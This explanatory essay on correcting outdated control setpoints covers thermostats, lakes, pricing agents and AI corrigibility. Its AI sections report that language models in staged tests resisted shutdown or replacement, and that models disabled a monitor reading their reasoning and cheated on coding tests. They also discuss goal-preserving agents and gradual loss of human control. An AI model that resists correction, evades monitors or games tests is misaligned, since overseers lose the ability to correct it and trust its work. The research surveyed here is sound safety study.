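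Holling offers birds and mammals as a counterexample to his own argument. They keep their body temperature within a narrow band, dangerously close to the lethal limit, and they thrive. He found that they can survive internal temperatures across a range of only about 20 degrees, compared with about 40 for land animals that regulate their temperature less tightly. Tight control therefore reduces the margin for error, as he had argued, but it doesn't have to end in collapse. He also came to think that the pathology was often temporary, because a crisis could force an agency to learn and change course.

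For such dependence, Meadows advises rebuilding the system's own abilities before withdrawing the support. A farmer might bring back crop rotation and the pests' natural enemies before giving up pesticide. Some dependence is worth keeping, and she gives smallpox vaccination as an example. But suppose a hospital has let a program assign its beds for ten years, and the staff who used to do it by hand have left. Switching the program off would cause chaos even if its target were clearly wrong, so the hospital would first have to train people to do the job again.

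### An agent that protects its goal

The thermostat counteracts disturbances to the temperature but does not resist changes to its setpoint. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent with a goal would also try to stop people from changing that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the central idea, instrumental convergence, as the claim that some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. Suggested examples include staying in operation and keeping one's present goals.

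Suppose a planning program runs the heating, and its goal is to keep the room as close to 20 degrees as possible. It predicts what will happen if the overseer changes that goal to 17, and what will happen if it locks the dial first. The change would leave the room 3 degrees below the current goal, while locking the dial would keep it at 20. The program ranks both outcomes by its current goal, so it locks the dial without any fear of change or hostility toward the overseer.

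If the program judged each outcome by the goal it would have at that time, both outcomes would score perfectly, and it would have no reason to lock the dial. But it could then also score well by giving itself an easier goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed this risk mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its current goal. Judging by its current goal keeps an agent from rewriting that goal, but also gives it a reason to stop others from doing so. Researchers working on formal corrigibility are looking for ways around this.

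The argument identifies a reason to resist, which isn't the same as a prediction that an agent will resist:

- The philosopher Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards such choices and don't guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the argument, concedes that it yields an incentive and not a prediction.
- *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that an agent may have many goals, so the argument has to hold for whole sets of goals. If one of them is to follow the operator's instructions, for instance, locking the dial may no longer be the best choice.
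- *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a mathematical version of the argument. What would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values, it argues, says little about what this particular agent will do.

An agent may even have a reason to accept a new goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is ordered to protect ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, it rewrites its goal.

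Since late 2024, several research groups have tested whether language models resist shutdown or replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews their work. In staged situations, some models interfered with a shutdown or with plans to replace them, while others nearly always complied. Clear instructions made resistance rarer but did not always end it, and further training greatly reduced at least one form of it. The researchers often designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, and Chin found no confirmed case outside controlled research.

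The tests don't settle why the models resisted. Palisade Research, which ran some of them, suggests that training rewards models for finishing tasks, so they may learn to work around obstacles. A model with that habit could disable a shutdown program without considering what would happen to its goal, which would make it more like the thermostat than like Bostrom's agent. But models resisted more when the testers told them they would never run again, which fits the goal-preservation argument better. Chin points out that persistence also makes an agent useful for long tasks. Developers therefore can't simply remove it, and have to train agents to treat a human correction differently from an ordinary obstacle.

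### Which remedy fits which defence

| Defence | What it looks like from outside | What works |
|---|---|---|
| Integral action | The variable moves, then returns, while the controller works harder than before | Change the setpoint |
| Integral windup | The system overshoots after the push ends, or reacts late to a new setpoint | Stop the running sum from growing at the limit |
| Policy resistance | The variable barely moves, while several parties put in more and more effort | Ease off, and look for a goal the parties share |
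| People moving in to share a benefit | The program delivers, but more people arrive and average conditions don't improve | Improve conditions elsewhere too, or find a more sensitive point |
| Dependence | People demand exemptions, subsidies or a return to the old policy | Build an alternative first, then withdraw gradually |
| Goal preservation | The agent interferes with the attempt to change it, perhaps in advance | Keep the means of correction out of its reach, and train it to accept correction |

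These differences often don't show in the regulated variable. In the heated room, only the heating showed that the overseer was still pushing. In an allocation system, the equivalent might be overtime, spending or the number of appeals.

A small, reversible change to the setpoint can help show why earlier corrections failed. If the system moves to the new value and stays there, the earlier corrections probably failed because they pushed the system without changing its setpoint. If the system follows the change at first but people then demand the old value back, resistance or dependence is the more likely cause. The test is less reliable for an agent that can plan, because it might accept a harmless trial and still resist a permanent change.

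Misdiagnosing why a system resists correction can lead to the wrong response. Easing off may calm a conflict between people, but it lets a thermostat bring back the old temperature. Several years' notice gives a mill town time to find other work, but the same notice would give a planning agent time to block the change. A system can also resist in more than one way at once. A hospital's program may start using a new target for assigning beds immediately, but the departments that lost beds may then persuade the managers to change it back.

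## Can a system made of correctable parts be impossible to correct?

The hospital's bed program accepted its new target straight away, but the hospital still went back to the old one. Researchers who work on corrigibility have mostly studied the easier half of this problem, how to build a single agent that accepts correction. Two recent papers describe designs that partly succeed, but neither would have helped the hospital much, because each agent in a group can obey its own supervisor while nobody oversees what the group does.

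### One agent and its off switch

Nate Soares and three colleagues brought the word "corrigible" into AI research in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five conditions roughly as follows:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
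- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- As long as nobody presses the button, it pursues its normal goal.

These conditions are hard to meet together. If an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if it is shut down, it has an incentive to keep people away from the shutdown button. If the designer gives it 11 points for shutting down, it has an incentive to press the button itself. Giving it exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but the right amount changes with every step of the task. Nayebi proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain class, which includes environments where the agent can rewrite its own reward.

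Nayebi therefore scores the agent separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that close off future options, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that doing better on the task can never make up for acting without approval.

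For example, let the weights be 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, and let the task score run from −10 to 10. The approval score is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it doesn't, so acting without approval loses the agent 86 points. It could gain at most 44 points on truthfulness, 21 on side effects and 20 on the task, or 85 in total, so it waits.

Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, such an agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If it has to learn the scores and makes small mistakes, the chance of a failure rises at most in proportion to those mistakes. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.01 points, the failure rate is at most 2.3 percent.

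The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It assumes that each safety margin is larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the most that the task can add to the score (119 in the example), and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round. But the margin that protects against side effects is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so it excludes any agent that plans far ahead. With so small a γ, the upper limit on the chance of failure also grows at least ninefold with each extra round. Unless the agent's errors are almost zero, the theorem says little after a few rounds, although the real failure rate might be far lower.

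The design also depends heavily on the person who approves the agent's plans. An agent that reprices 1,000 products every five minutes would need 288,000 approvals a day. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who rejects any plan that looks worse than shutting the agent down.

Attackers might also overwrite the agent's values. No test can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever misbehave, because someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if a given computer program eventually stops, and no method can predict for every program whether it will stop. Nayebi proves that an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps, but the resulting certificate covers only those steps.

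### Paying an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead changes the agent's goal. In one example, a robot has to reach a target, and on the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points, the detour to the button loses 2, and the tile triggers a request half the time.

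| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse to shut down | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept | 8 | 8.1 |

If the robot accepts shutdown, the transformed goal gives it the reward its route would have brought had it refused, plus a small bonus, here 0.1, that makes accepting slightly better than refusing. Refusing takes nothing away from the route's reward, so the detour to the button is never worthwhile. The robot also gains nothing by staying on, because it gets its reward when it chooses the plan and gives no weight to later rewards.

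Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't include keeping that goal. Until somebody requests a change, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal, provided that which goal it has doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. In simple simulated worlds, agents trained on the transformed goal mostly behaved as intended.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found intent to cheat. When the instructions said that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time on average. With the transformed goal in the instructions, that figure fell to 1 percent, but the models still cheated in 92 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent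 before.

The method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking changes when blocking them has no downside for the agent. An extension covers agents that the first agent creates, but it needs a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones, and Hudson doesn't offer a general way to draw up that list. An agent can also disable its own off switch by accident. Hudson warns that people could use an agent's openness to changes to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests. Somebody therefore has to decide who may send changes, and neither construction can determine who that should be.

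### Four obedient pricing agents

Suppose four shops each use a pricing agent that meets all five conditions. Their goods cost nothing to make, and each shop's weekly sales are

sales = 100 − 2 × own price + average price of the other three

As in the earlier example with two sellers, the competitive price is 33.33 and the monopoly price is 50. All four agents charge 50, and each shop earns 2,500 a week. If one shop undercuts, the agents charge 33.33 for the next three weeks and then go back to 50.

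One owner decides that 50 is unfair and tells her agent to charge 37.50, which it does at once. She earns 2,812 that week, 312 more than usual, but only 2,222 in each of the next three weeks. Over the four weeks, the cut costs her about 520. If she cuts again every time the others return to 50, she averages 2,370 a week, 5 percent less than before.

Each owner can change her own agent's price at any time but can't set the market price. Switching the agents off doesn't solve the problem either, because an owner who sets prices by hand faces the same rivals and has to make the same calculations. Customers pay 50 percent more than the competitive price and can't instruct any of the agents.

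So a system isn't necessarily correctable just because its parts are. The argument has three premises: the price depends on several owners, no owner gains by changing course alone, and nobody can give an order that binds them all.

A single owner could lower all four prices with one order, but an owner who wanted the most profit would have no reason to, because it would choose 50 anyway. Customers would be no better off. A regulator would help them more if it could impose damages that cancel the whole overcharge, as in the earlier example.

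The second premise fails if rivals are slow to notice. If they took three weeks to respond, the owner would gain 937 from her price cut before losing 833, so undercutting would be profitable. The premise also seems to fail for some real agents. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, a language model that charged less than its rival earned more. And an owner can always accept the 5 percent loss, which would give customers lower prices most of the time. This market is therefore possible to correct, though doing so is unprofitable for anyone in a position to do it.

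### The production web

The shop owners at least profit from the high price. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a process that eventually harms the owners too. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls something a group does a "robust agent-agnostic process" if it tends to continue no matter which members carry out the steps. For example, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it.

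The main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do their managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can run without people or outside suppliers. They sell cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. People understand that these companies no longer serve them only after becoming too dependent on the companies to stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

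Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up instead of losing their customers to digital currencies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose business. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production in every version. Critch sees this pressure as a control loop with no particular person or machine in charge.

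One remedy is to make sure that every agent strongly prefers not to push people aside. Another is to reduce the competitive pressure, for instance through agreements between companies. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. Such processes can also be useful, and he supports a proposal for competing regulators that could keep up with new technology.

Critics in the comments objected that the story assumes the failure it is meant to explain. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would warn them where things were heading and wouldn't let them starve. Serving people needn't cost much either. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner saves, an owner who saves 95 percent while everyone else saves 99 percent still keeps 69 percent of her original share of the world's wealth after the economy grows 10,000-fold. Governments could also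 step in, since they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction.

The reply was that a company's directors might give up control one step at a time. At first, the AI that runs the company checks its decisions with them. The checks slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to check less often, and it does. Every board wishes the others would stop reducing checks, but the boards can't reach an agreement. The critics say that an AI that keeps its directors happy while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned, and that the remedy is to build better AI.

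Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means, but much of it depends on how much a company loses by keeping people in charge and how hard it is for companies or governments to agree on limits. If a company loses only 1 percent of its growth by keeping its checks, the directors can afford them, but if it loses half, even an honest AI can only tell them that they are in a trap. The story includes no estimate of either quantity. One reader who praised Critch's essay also pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

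### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. It says that people influence these institutions explicitly, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions need their work. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour, and workers spend that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

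If AI does nearly all of this work, the implicit influence disappears and the explicit kind weakens. For example, a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI in this way to one that lives on oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. They stress that society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions.

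They also argue that a remedy in one place can cause trouble in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. The money keeps these people fed, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The payments last only as long as those in power want to continue them.

Much of this assumes that AI replaces people almost everywhere. If hospitals, armies or power stations still need people who can refuse an order, some of the implicit influence remains. The comparison with oil states makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it would be in an established democracy. The paper doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is.

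Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their work or status tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. People may act before the technology arrives, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. Countries also differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control of its companies. Jedlička therefore expects many paths, some violent, instead of one smooth decline.

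This is a fair criticism of the idea that disempowerment would be uniform and largely unopposed, but the earlier paper does address resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, while AI could help governments break up protests. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

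Resisting a system also doesn't necessarily correct it. By Jedlička's own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A riot may be only another disturbance to the system, like the lodger's open window. The screenwriters asked for new rules, which could last longer.

### Who supplies the reference?

In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully that feedback is the cure. A simple example supports this. Suppose each new generation of an AI system moves 1 unit further from what its designers intended. After fifty generations, the gap is 50 units. But if the designers measure the gap after each generation and remove half of it, it never exceeds 2. The designers don't need perfect tools as long as they keep measuring and correcting.

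The designers must, however, measure drift from their original intention. If they compare each generation only with the previous one, they find a gap of 1 and remove half of it. After fifty generations the system is 25 units from where it should be, although every check seemed successful. Scientists made the same mistake when they compared fish stocks only with the levels at the start of their own careers.

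For a single AI system, the developer can supply the reference, perhaps as a written statement of how the system should behave. An economy has no such document, but elections, courts, prices and public protest all provide references, which often conflict. For instance, landlords and tenants would correct the same rent in opposite directions. A fixed reference can also go out of date, as the rule curve at Lake Mendocino did.

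Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the choice of goals part of what control means. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. A person, a group or all of humanity can have control in this sense. They say it requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later
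- a working loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts
- enough power and flexibility to deal with whatever gets in the way
- smaller goals that fit the larger ones and one another

These requirements help to explain what the shops' customers lack. They can see the price, and each would like it to be lower, but they have no way to decide on a goal together or act on it. A competition authority could do both for them, but one with ten investigators for a thousand markets would lack the power and flexibility to deal with every market.

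Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In the market with four shops, no agent has taken power from anybody. Control is also relative, since each owner controls her own agent while the customers have no control over the price. The framework is a set of definitions and doesn't predict how often control fails. But it shows why asking whether people control each of their AI systems isn't enough, since they might control every one and still not get what they want from all of them together.

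### Goals that outlast the people who chose them

Human institutions get some correction without anyone planning it, because founders die and their successors understand the rules differently or stop caring about them. This can ruin a good institution, but it has also helped to end many bad ones. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do about anything a person can) could remove this form of correction by preserving goals for very long periods.

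Digital copying could make a goal last this long. Suppose a computer stores a goal in one file that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption each year. On average, the goal survives for about 1,000 years. Now suppose the computer keeps five copies, compares them every year and restores any that differ from the majority. The goal is lost only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100 million each year, so the goal survives for about 100 million years on average.

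This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but an attacker or a shared software fault could change all five at once. Carrying out the stored goal would also take machines that understand it, keep working and can defend themselves against anyone who wants something else. So the argument is about what could become possible, not a prediction that anybody will do it.

Even so, the copying adds to the risk from an outdated setpoint, because it protects a goal equally well whether the goal is wise, foolish or out of date. The computer cannot distinguish a deliberate change to one copy from corruption. To keep such a system correctable, its designers would have to build in a way to change all the copies together.

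### Conditions for a correctable whole

The five conditions from 2015 describe a single agent. The list below applies the same idea to a whole system of agents, companies, rules and machines. It is a synthesis of the arguments in this section and the earlier cases, and does not appear in any single source.

| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Some person or body is entitled to order a change to the whole system | The four shops, where each owner could give orders only to her own agent |
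| Channel | The order can change what the system holds steady | The lodger, who could open a window but couldn't reach the thermostat |
| Propagation | The change reaches every part, including copies and successors, and stays there | The AWS outage, where one copy of a program replaced a newer plan with an old one |
| Reversibility | The system can leave its present state, and people can undo a correction that proves wrong | The lake that stayed green after the storm |
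| Speed | The correction takes effect while it can still prevent the harm | Lake Mendocino, which got its new manual almost thirteen years after the release |

Authority is the hardest of these to supply by engineering. Hudson's method makes an agent accept changes that come through approved channels, but people have to approve the channels. For a system that crosses borders, such as the production web, there may be nobody with the authority to approve them. An agreement between governments could create that authority, but only for the countries that sign and only as long as they comply.

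The conditions can also conflict. Many independent parts make a system harder to correct but also harder to misuse. A central authority with a direct channel to every part can correct a system quickly, but it can spread a mistake just as quickly. Romania's government had the authority and the means to ban abortion, and women and children suffered for more than two decades before a new government repealed the ban. Reversibility, courts and elections protect people from an authority that is wrong, although courts and elections take time.

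A system could meet all five conditions and still do harm if nobody corrects it or if those in charge want the wrong thing. Nayebi's result that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial also applies to whole systems.

Suppose a regulator wants to lower prices in the market with four shops. A competition law gives it authority, and damages give it a way to influence prices because they change which price is most profitable. The damages must apply to all four shops and to any new ones, or the change won't spread through the market. If the regulator later finds that its estimate of the competitive price was too low, it must be able to revise the estimate before shops close. Speed is likely to be the weak point. The agents respond to a price cut within a week, but the American case against RealPage took from August 2024 to May 2026 to produce a court-approved settlement. A regulator that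 took as long would leave customers paying 50 instead of 33.33 for about ninety weeks.

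## How can an outdated target be noticed and changed in time?

The ninety weeks of high prices in the last example are counted from when the regulator went to court. Customers would have been overpaying for longer than that, because somebody first had to notice the problem. The regulated reading seldom reveals an outdated target, because the controller keeps the reading at that target. Other signs are noisier, and most can also have harmless causes.

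### Watching the controller's effort

In the heated room with the open window, only the heating showed that anything had happened. According to *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault detectors on a helicopter, feedback also weakens the visible effect of a fault in a machine, so faults are harder to detect while a controller is at work. *Physiological Network Is Disrupted in Severe COVID-19* describes a similar pattern in the body, where some variables stay steady because others absorb the disturbance. Someone who is bleeding, for instance, may keep a normal blood pressure for a while because the heart beats faster.

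Drones provide a more direct test. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) describe flying a small drone 247 times with its propeller blades damaged by 0, 10 or 15 percent. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 percent damage, and occasionally at 15 percent in demanding flight. At 10 percent it still followed almost the same path as an undamaged drone.

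The rotor speeds, which the controller adjusts, did change. When a damaged drone was compared with an undamaged one, the damaged drone's rotor speeds had higher autocorrelation (how closely each reading resembles the one before it) 59 percent of the time at 10 percent damage and 76 percent of the time at 15 percent damage. Chance would give 50 percent.

Van Beers and colleagues point out that this signal doesn't show what is wrong or how close the drone is to losing control. It also requires a record of normal flight for comparison, and that record would be misleading if the drone was already close to failure when new.

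A system's effort is an even weaker clue that its setpoint is outdated. An open window makes the heating work harder even if 20 degrees is the right temperature. And if the occupants come to need 23 degrees instead, the heating doesn't change. A rise in effort is therefore a reason to investigate, but steady effort doesn't show that the setpoint is right.

### Why a system slows down near a tipping point

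Ecologists also use autocorrelation to look for approaching regime shifts. In theory, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) explains that slower recovery can appear in the data as higher variance and autocorrelation.

The lake model shows why. Suppose a little extra nutrient enters a clear lake. Losses remove it at a rate of 1, while recycling adds to it at a rate equal to the slope of the recycling curve. The extra nutrient therefore shrinks at the rate

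r = 1 − 8x⁷/(1 + x⁸)²

At the tipping point r is zero, so nothing pulls the lake back. If one small random shock arrives per unit of time, a share φ = e^(−r) of it remains when the next one arrives. This share is also the autocorrelation between successive readings. What remains of past shocks adds up, so the variance of x is 1/(1 − φ²) times the variance of a single shock.

| Input a | Recovery rate r | Autocorrelation φ | Variance, relative to a single shock |
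|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.00 |

This lake tips at an input of 0.66, and most of the rise in autocorrelation comes just before that. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it rises by only 0.11. An estimate from 50 readings at each input would typically be off by about 0.13, so an observer could easily miss the early rise. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point, later than a one-variable model like this one would suggest.

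These warning signs do occur in real systems. Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory populations of yeast and of cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. In a larger experiment, researchers added a predator to a lake, left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison, and saw warning signs before the food web shifted. In all three cases the researchers had good reason to expect a tipping point and were driving the system towards it, two advantages that a manager watching an unfamiliar lake does not have.

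### Missed shifts and false alarms

Some shifts come without these signs. A storm that turns a clear lake green gives no statistical warning, because the lake hasn't been slowing down. Boettiger and colleagues also review a model of a hunted prey population in which variance falls as the population approaches collapse, and another in which the signs appear only among the young animals.

False alarms have several causes too. In one model in their review, a prey population declines smoothly as predation increases, without a tipping point, but its variance and autocorrelation still rise. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show these signs but never tip.

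O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested many early warning indicators on plankton records from nine lakes. They treated plant and animal plankton separately, giving 18 cases, and judged that only four had passed a true tipping point. Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined several species, correctly classified 59 percent of monthly records and 71 percent of yearly ones, but the uncertainty was wide enough that its true accuracy could be no better than chance. These results were close to a best case because the team used whichever way of removing trends and seasons worked best for each method.

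One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92 percent of the monthly records that led up to a tipping point, but correctly cleared only 20 percent of the others. The study had 44 records that led to a tipping point and 242 that didn't. At those rates, the model would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones, so only 17 percent of its alarms would be right. Someone who raised an alarm for every record would be right 15 percent of the time.

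A stricter warning threshold reduces false alarms but misses more collapses. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports population experiments in which a loose threshold gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but with a false-positive rate above 50 percent. A strict threshold cut that rate to about 10 percent but caught at most 65 percent of the collapses.

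Honeybees regulate the temperature of their hives, keeping it near 35 degrees in summer. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. In some hives the temperature stayed level while the colony shrank.

The table shows how often each indicator would rank a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one. Again, 50 percent is chance.

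| Indicator | From daily averages | From readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

The plain fall in temperature worked best, and it worked better with the frequent readings, probably because daily averaging had removed useful detail. With only ten hives, these percentages are very uncertain. In simulations by Proverbio and colleagues, a year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal. In a 27-year simulation, the signs took more than four years to become detectable, while infested colonies can die within one or two.

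Averaging the data can remove a warning, and managers can also remove it from the system itself, as Carpenter and colleagues noted about smoothing. Suppose a lake manager starts to cancel 80 percent of every shock while the input rises from 0.4 to 0.65. Without the manager, the variance would rise from 1.16 to 2.00, as in the table. Cancelling the shocks multiplies the variance by 0.04, so it falls to 0.08 instead. The autocorrelation would still rise in this simple case, but it could also fall if the manager responded to the lake's readings instead of to the shocks.

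Even a perfect indicator of this kind would miss many outdated setpoints, because it detects only a loss of stability. A thermostat that holds an office at an unsuitable 22 degrees is stable, and so was the health-care program that ranked patients by cost.

### Ashby's second loop

W. Ross Ashby's "ultrastable" system can change its own settings without a forecast. It has a fast feedback loop that handles everyday disturbances and a much slower one that monitors the essential variables, which must stay within limits for the system to survive. The slow loop acts only when one of these variables crosses its limit. It then tries new settings for the fast loop until the variable is back within its limits.

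Ashby compared an autopilot with the homeostat, a machine he had built in 1948 to demonstrate the idea. In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes, he imagines an aircraft with its controls connected in reverse. The autopilot would increase every roll and "persist in its wrong action to the very end". The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger changes in its settings until one of them levelled the plane.

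Suppose the backwards-wired thermostat, which let the room cool to 6.5 degrees, had a second loop that reversed the wiring whenever the room was below 10. The room would then warm to 13.25, 16.6 and 18.3 degrees. The first change works because the wiring has only two settings. If only one setting in a thousand worked and the loop tried settings at random, it would need about a thousand tries on average.

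The second loop also acts only after an essential variable has left its safe range. This delay is acceptable in a room that can warm up again, but a lake that has turned green may not recover when the input returns to its old level. The limits of the safe range can become outdated too, and nothing in the design revises them. Nguy notes that Ashby mentioned the possibility of changing a system's sub-goals but left it out of his formal theory.

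### An experiment on waiting for evidence

In July 2026, Nguy proposed moving a setpoint only when there is enough evidence that it is wrong. He tested this in a preregistered simulation, meaning he fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance.

The task resembles that of a clinic that orders a further test for every patient whose risk score reaches a cut-off. The penalty was 1 point for an unnecessary test and 2 points for a missed case. In each run of 4,000 decisions, the share of patients who needed the test changed every 1,000 decisions, from 35 percent to 15, then to 65, and back to 35. The best cut-off therefore moved from 0.496 to 0.552, then to 0.435, and back to 0.496. The program received the right answer for only about three-quarters of the patients, usually dozens of decisions later.

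Nguy compared five policies:

- *Fixed* kept the cut-off at 0.49, the best single value in earlier trial runs.
- *Newest outcomes* made small moves based on whatever answers had arrived since the last check.
- *Periodic reset* moved the cut-off at set intervals to the value that would have worked best on recent answers.
- *Waiting* sorted decisions into groups of 50 and used a group only once at least 35 of its answers were in. It took the oldest group first, used each group once, and discarded any that were too old.
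- *Matched* moved the cut-off by the same formula as *waiting*, but used the most recent answers without these restrictions.

Every policy ran on the same 100 simulated streams of patients. The table gives the average cost per 1,000 decisions, along with the results of two control scenarios.

| Policy | Three changes, as above | No change | A change every 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 74.8 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
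| Newest outcomes | 74.6 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| Periodic reset | 77.6 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| Matched | 74.8 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| Waiting | 75.9 | 73.6 | 75.4 |

Nguy had required the waiting policy to beat the matched one by at least 3 percent. Instead, its cost was 1.51 percent higher, and it did worse in 71 of the 100 runs. In 94 runs, it failed to get close to the new best cut-off within 1,000 decisions of the first change, and in 88 it failed to do so after the second. The matched policy was also slow, failing in 81 runs after the first change and 77 after the second, so waiting for evidence accounts for only part of the delay.

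Another part arose because both policies could change the cut-off by at most 0.01 every 50 decisions. At that rate, moving from 0.49 to 0.552 takes at least 350 decisions, and moving from there to 0.435 takes another 600. Nguy calculated that a policy with the same limit would cost about 5 percent less than the matched policy if it knew about every change as soon as it happened. If it learned of each change 100 decisions late, the saving would shrink to 1.6 percent, and at 150 decisions it would disappear.

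Leaving the cut-off alone did surprisingly well because the best values were never far from 0.49 and a late change could make things worse. But it did poorly in another test where conditions changed permanently. Nguy doubled the penalty for a missed case for the whole run without choosing a new fixed cut-off. The fixed policy then lost 110.8 points per 1,000 decisions, while the waiting policy lost 106.3 and the policy using the newest outcomes lost 103.1. So even a slow policy can be worthwhile if the new conditions last.

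Nguy gives a rough condition for when waiting can work:

recovery time ≤ evidence time < regime duration

Recovery time is how long the system takes to settle after a change of setpoint. Evidence time is how long outcomes take to become usable, and regime duration is how long conditions stay the same. Suppose a clinic's staff need two weeks to get used to a new cut-off, results take six weeks, and the mix of patients changes every thirteen weeks. The staff have adjusted and the results are available before the mix changes, so the clinic can revise the cut-off in time. If results took twenty weeks, each revision would suit an earlier mix of patients.

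Meeting the condition isn't enough. In the simulation, evidence usually became usable within about 200 decisions and conditions lasted for 1,000, but the waiting policy still failed. The clinic also needs time to act on the evidence, and the new cut-off needs time to take effect. Nguy now suggests asking whether the whole process can close the gap faster than harm builds up, but he has not yet tested this.

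This is one synthetic study with invented patients and costs and no physical process to control. It tested several rules together, so we can't tell whether the main problem was waiting, taking the oldest evidence first or using each group only once. Its percentages don't carry over to real clinics.

### What counts as evidence against a setpoint

Poor results don't necessarily mean that the setpoint is wrong. Nguy proposes five tests for evidence that could justify moving it:

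- It reflects what people need, and doesn't depend only on what the present policy happens to count.
- It bears on the setpoint itself.
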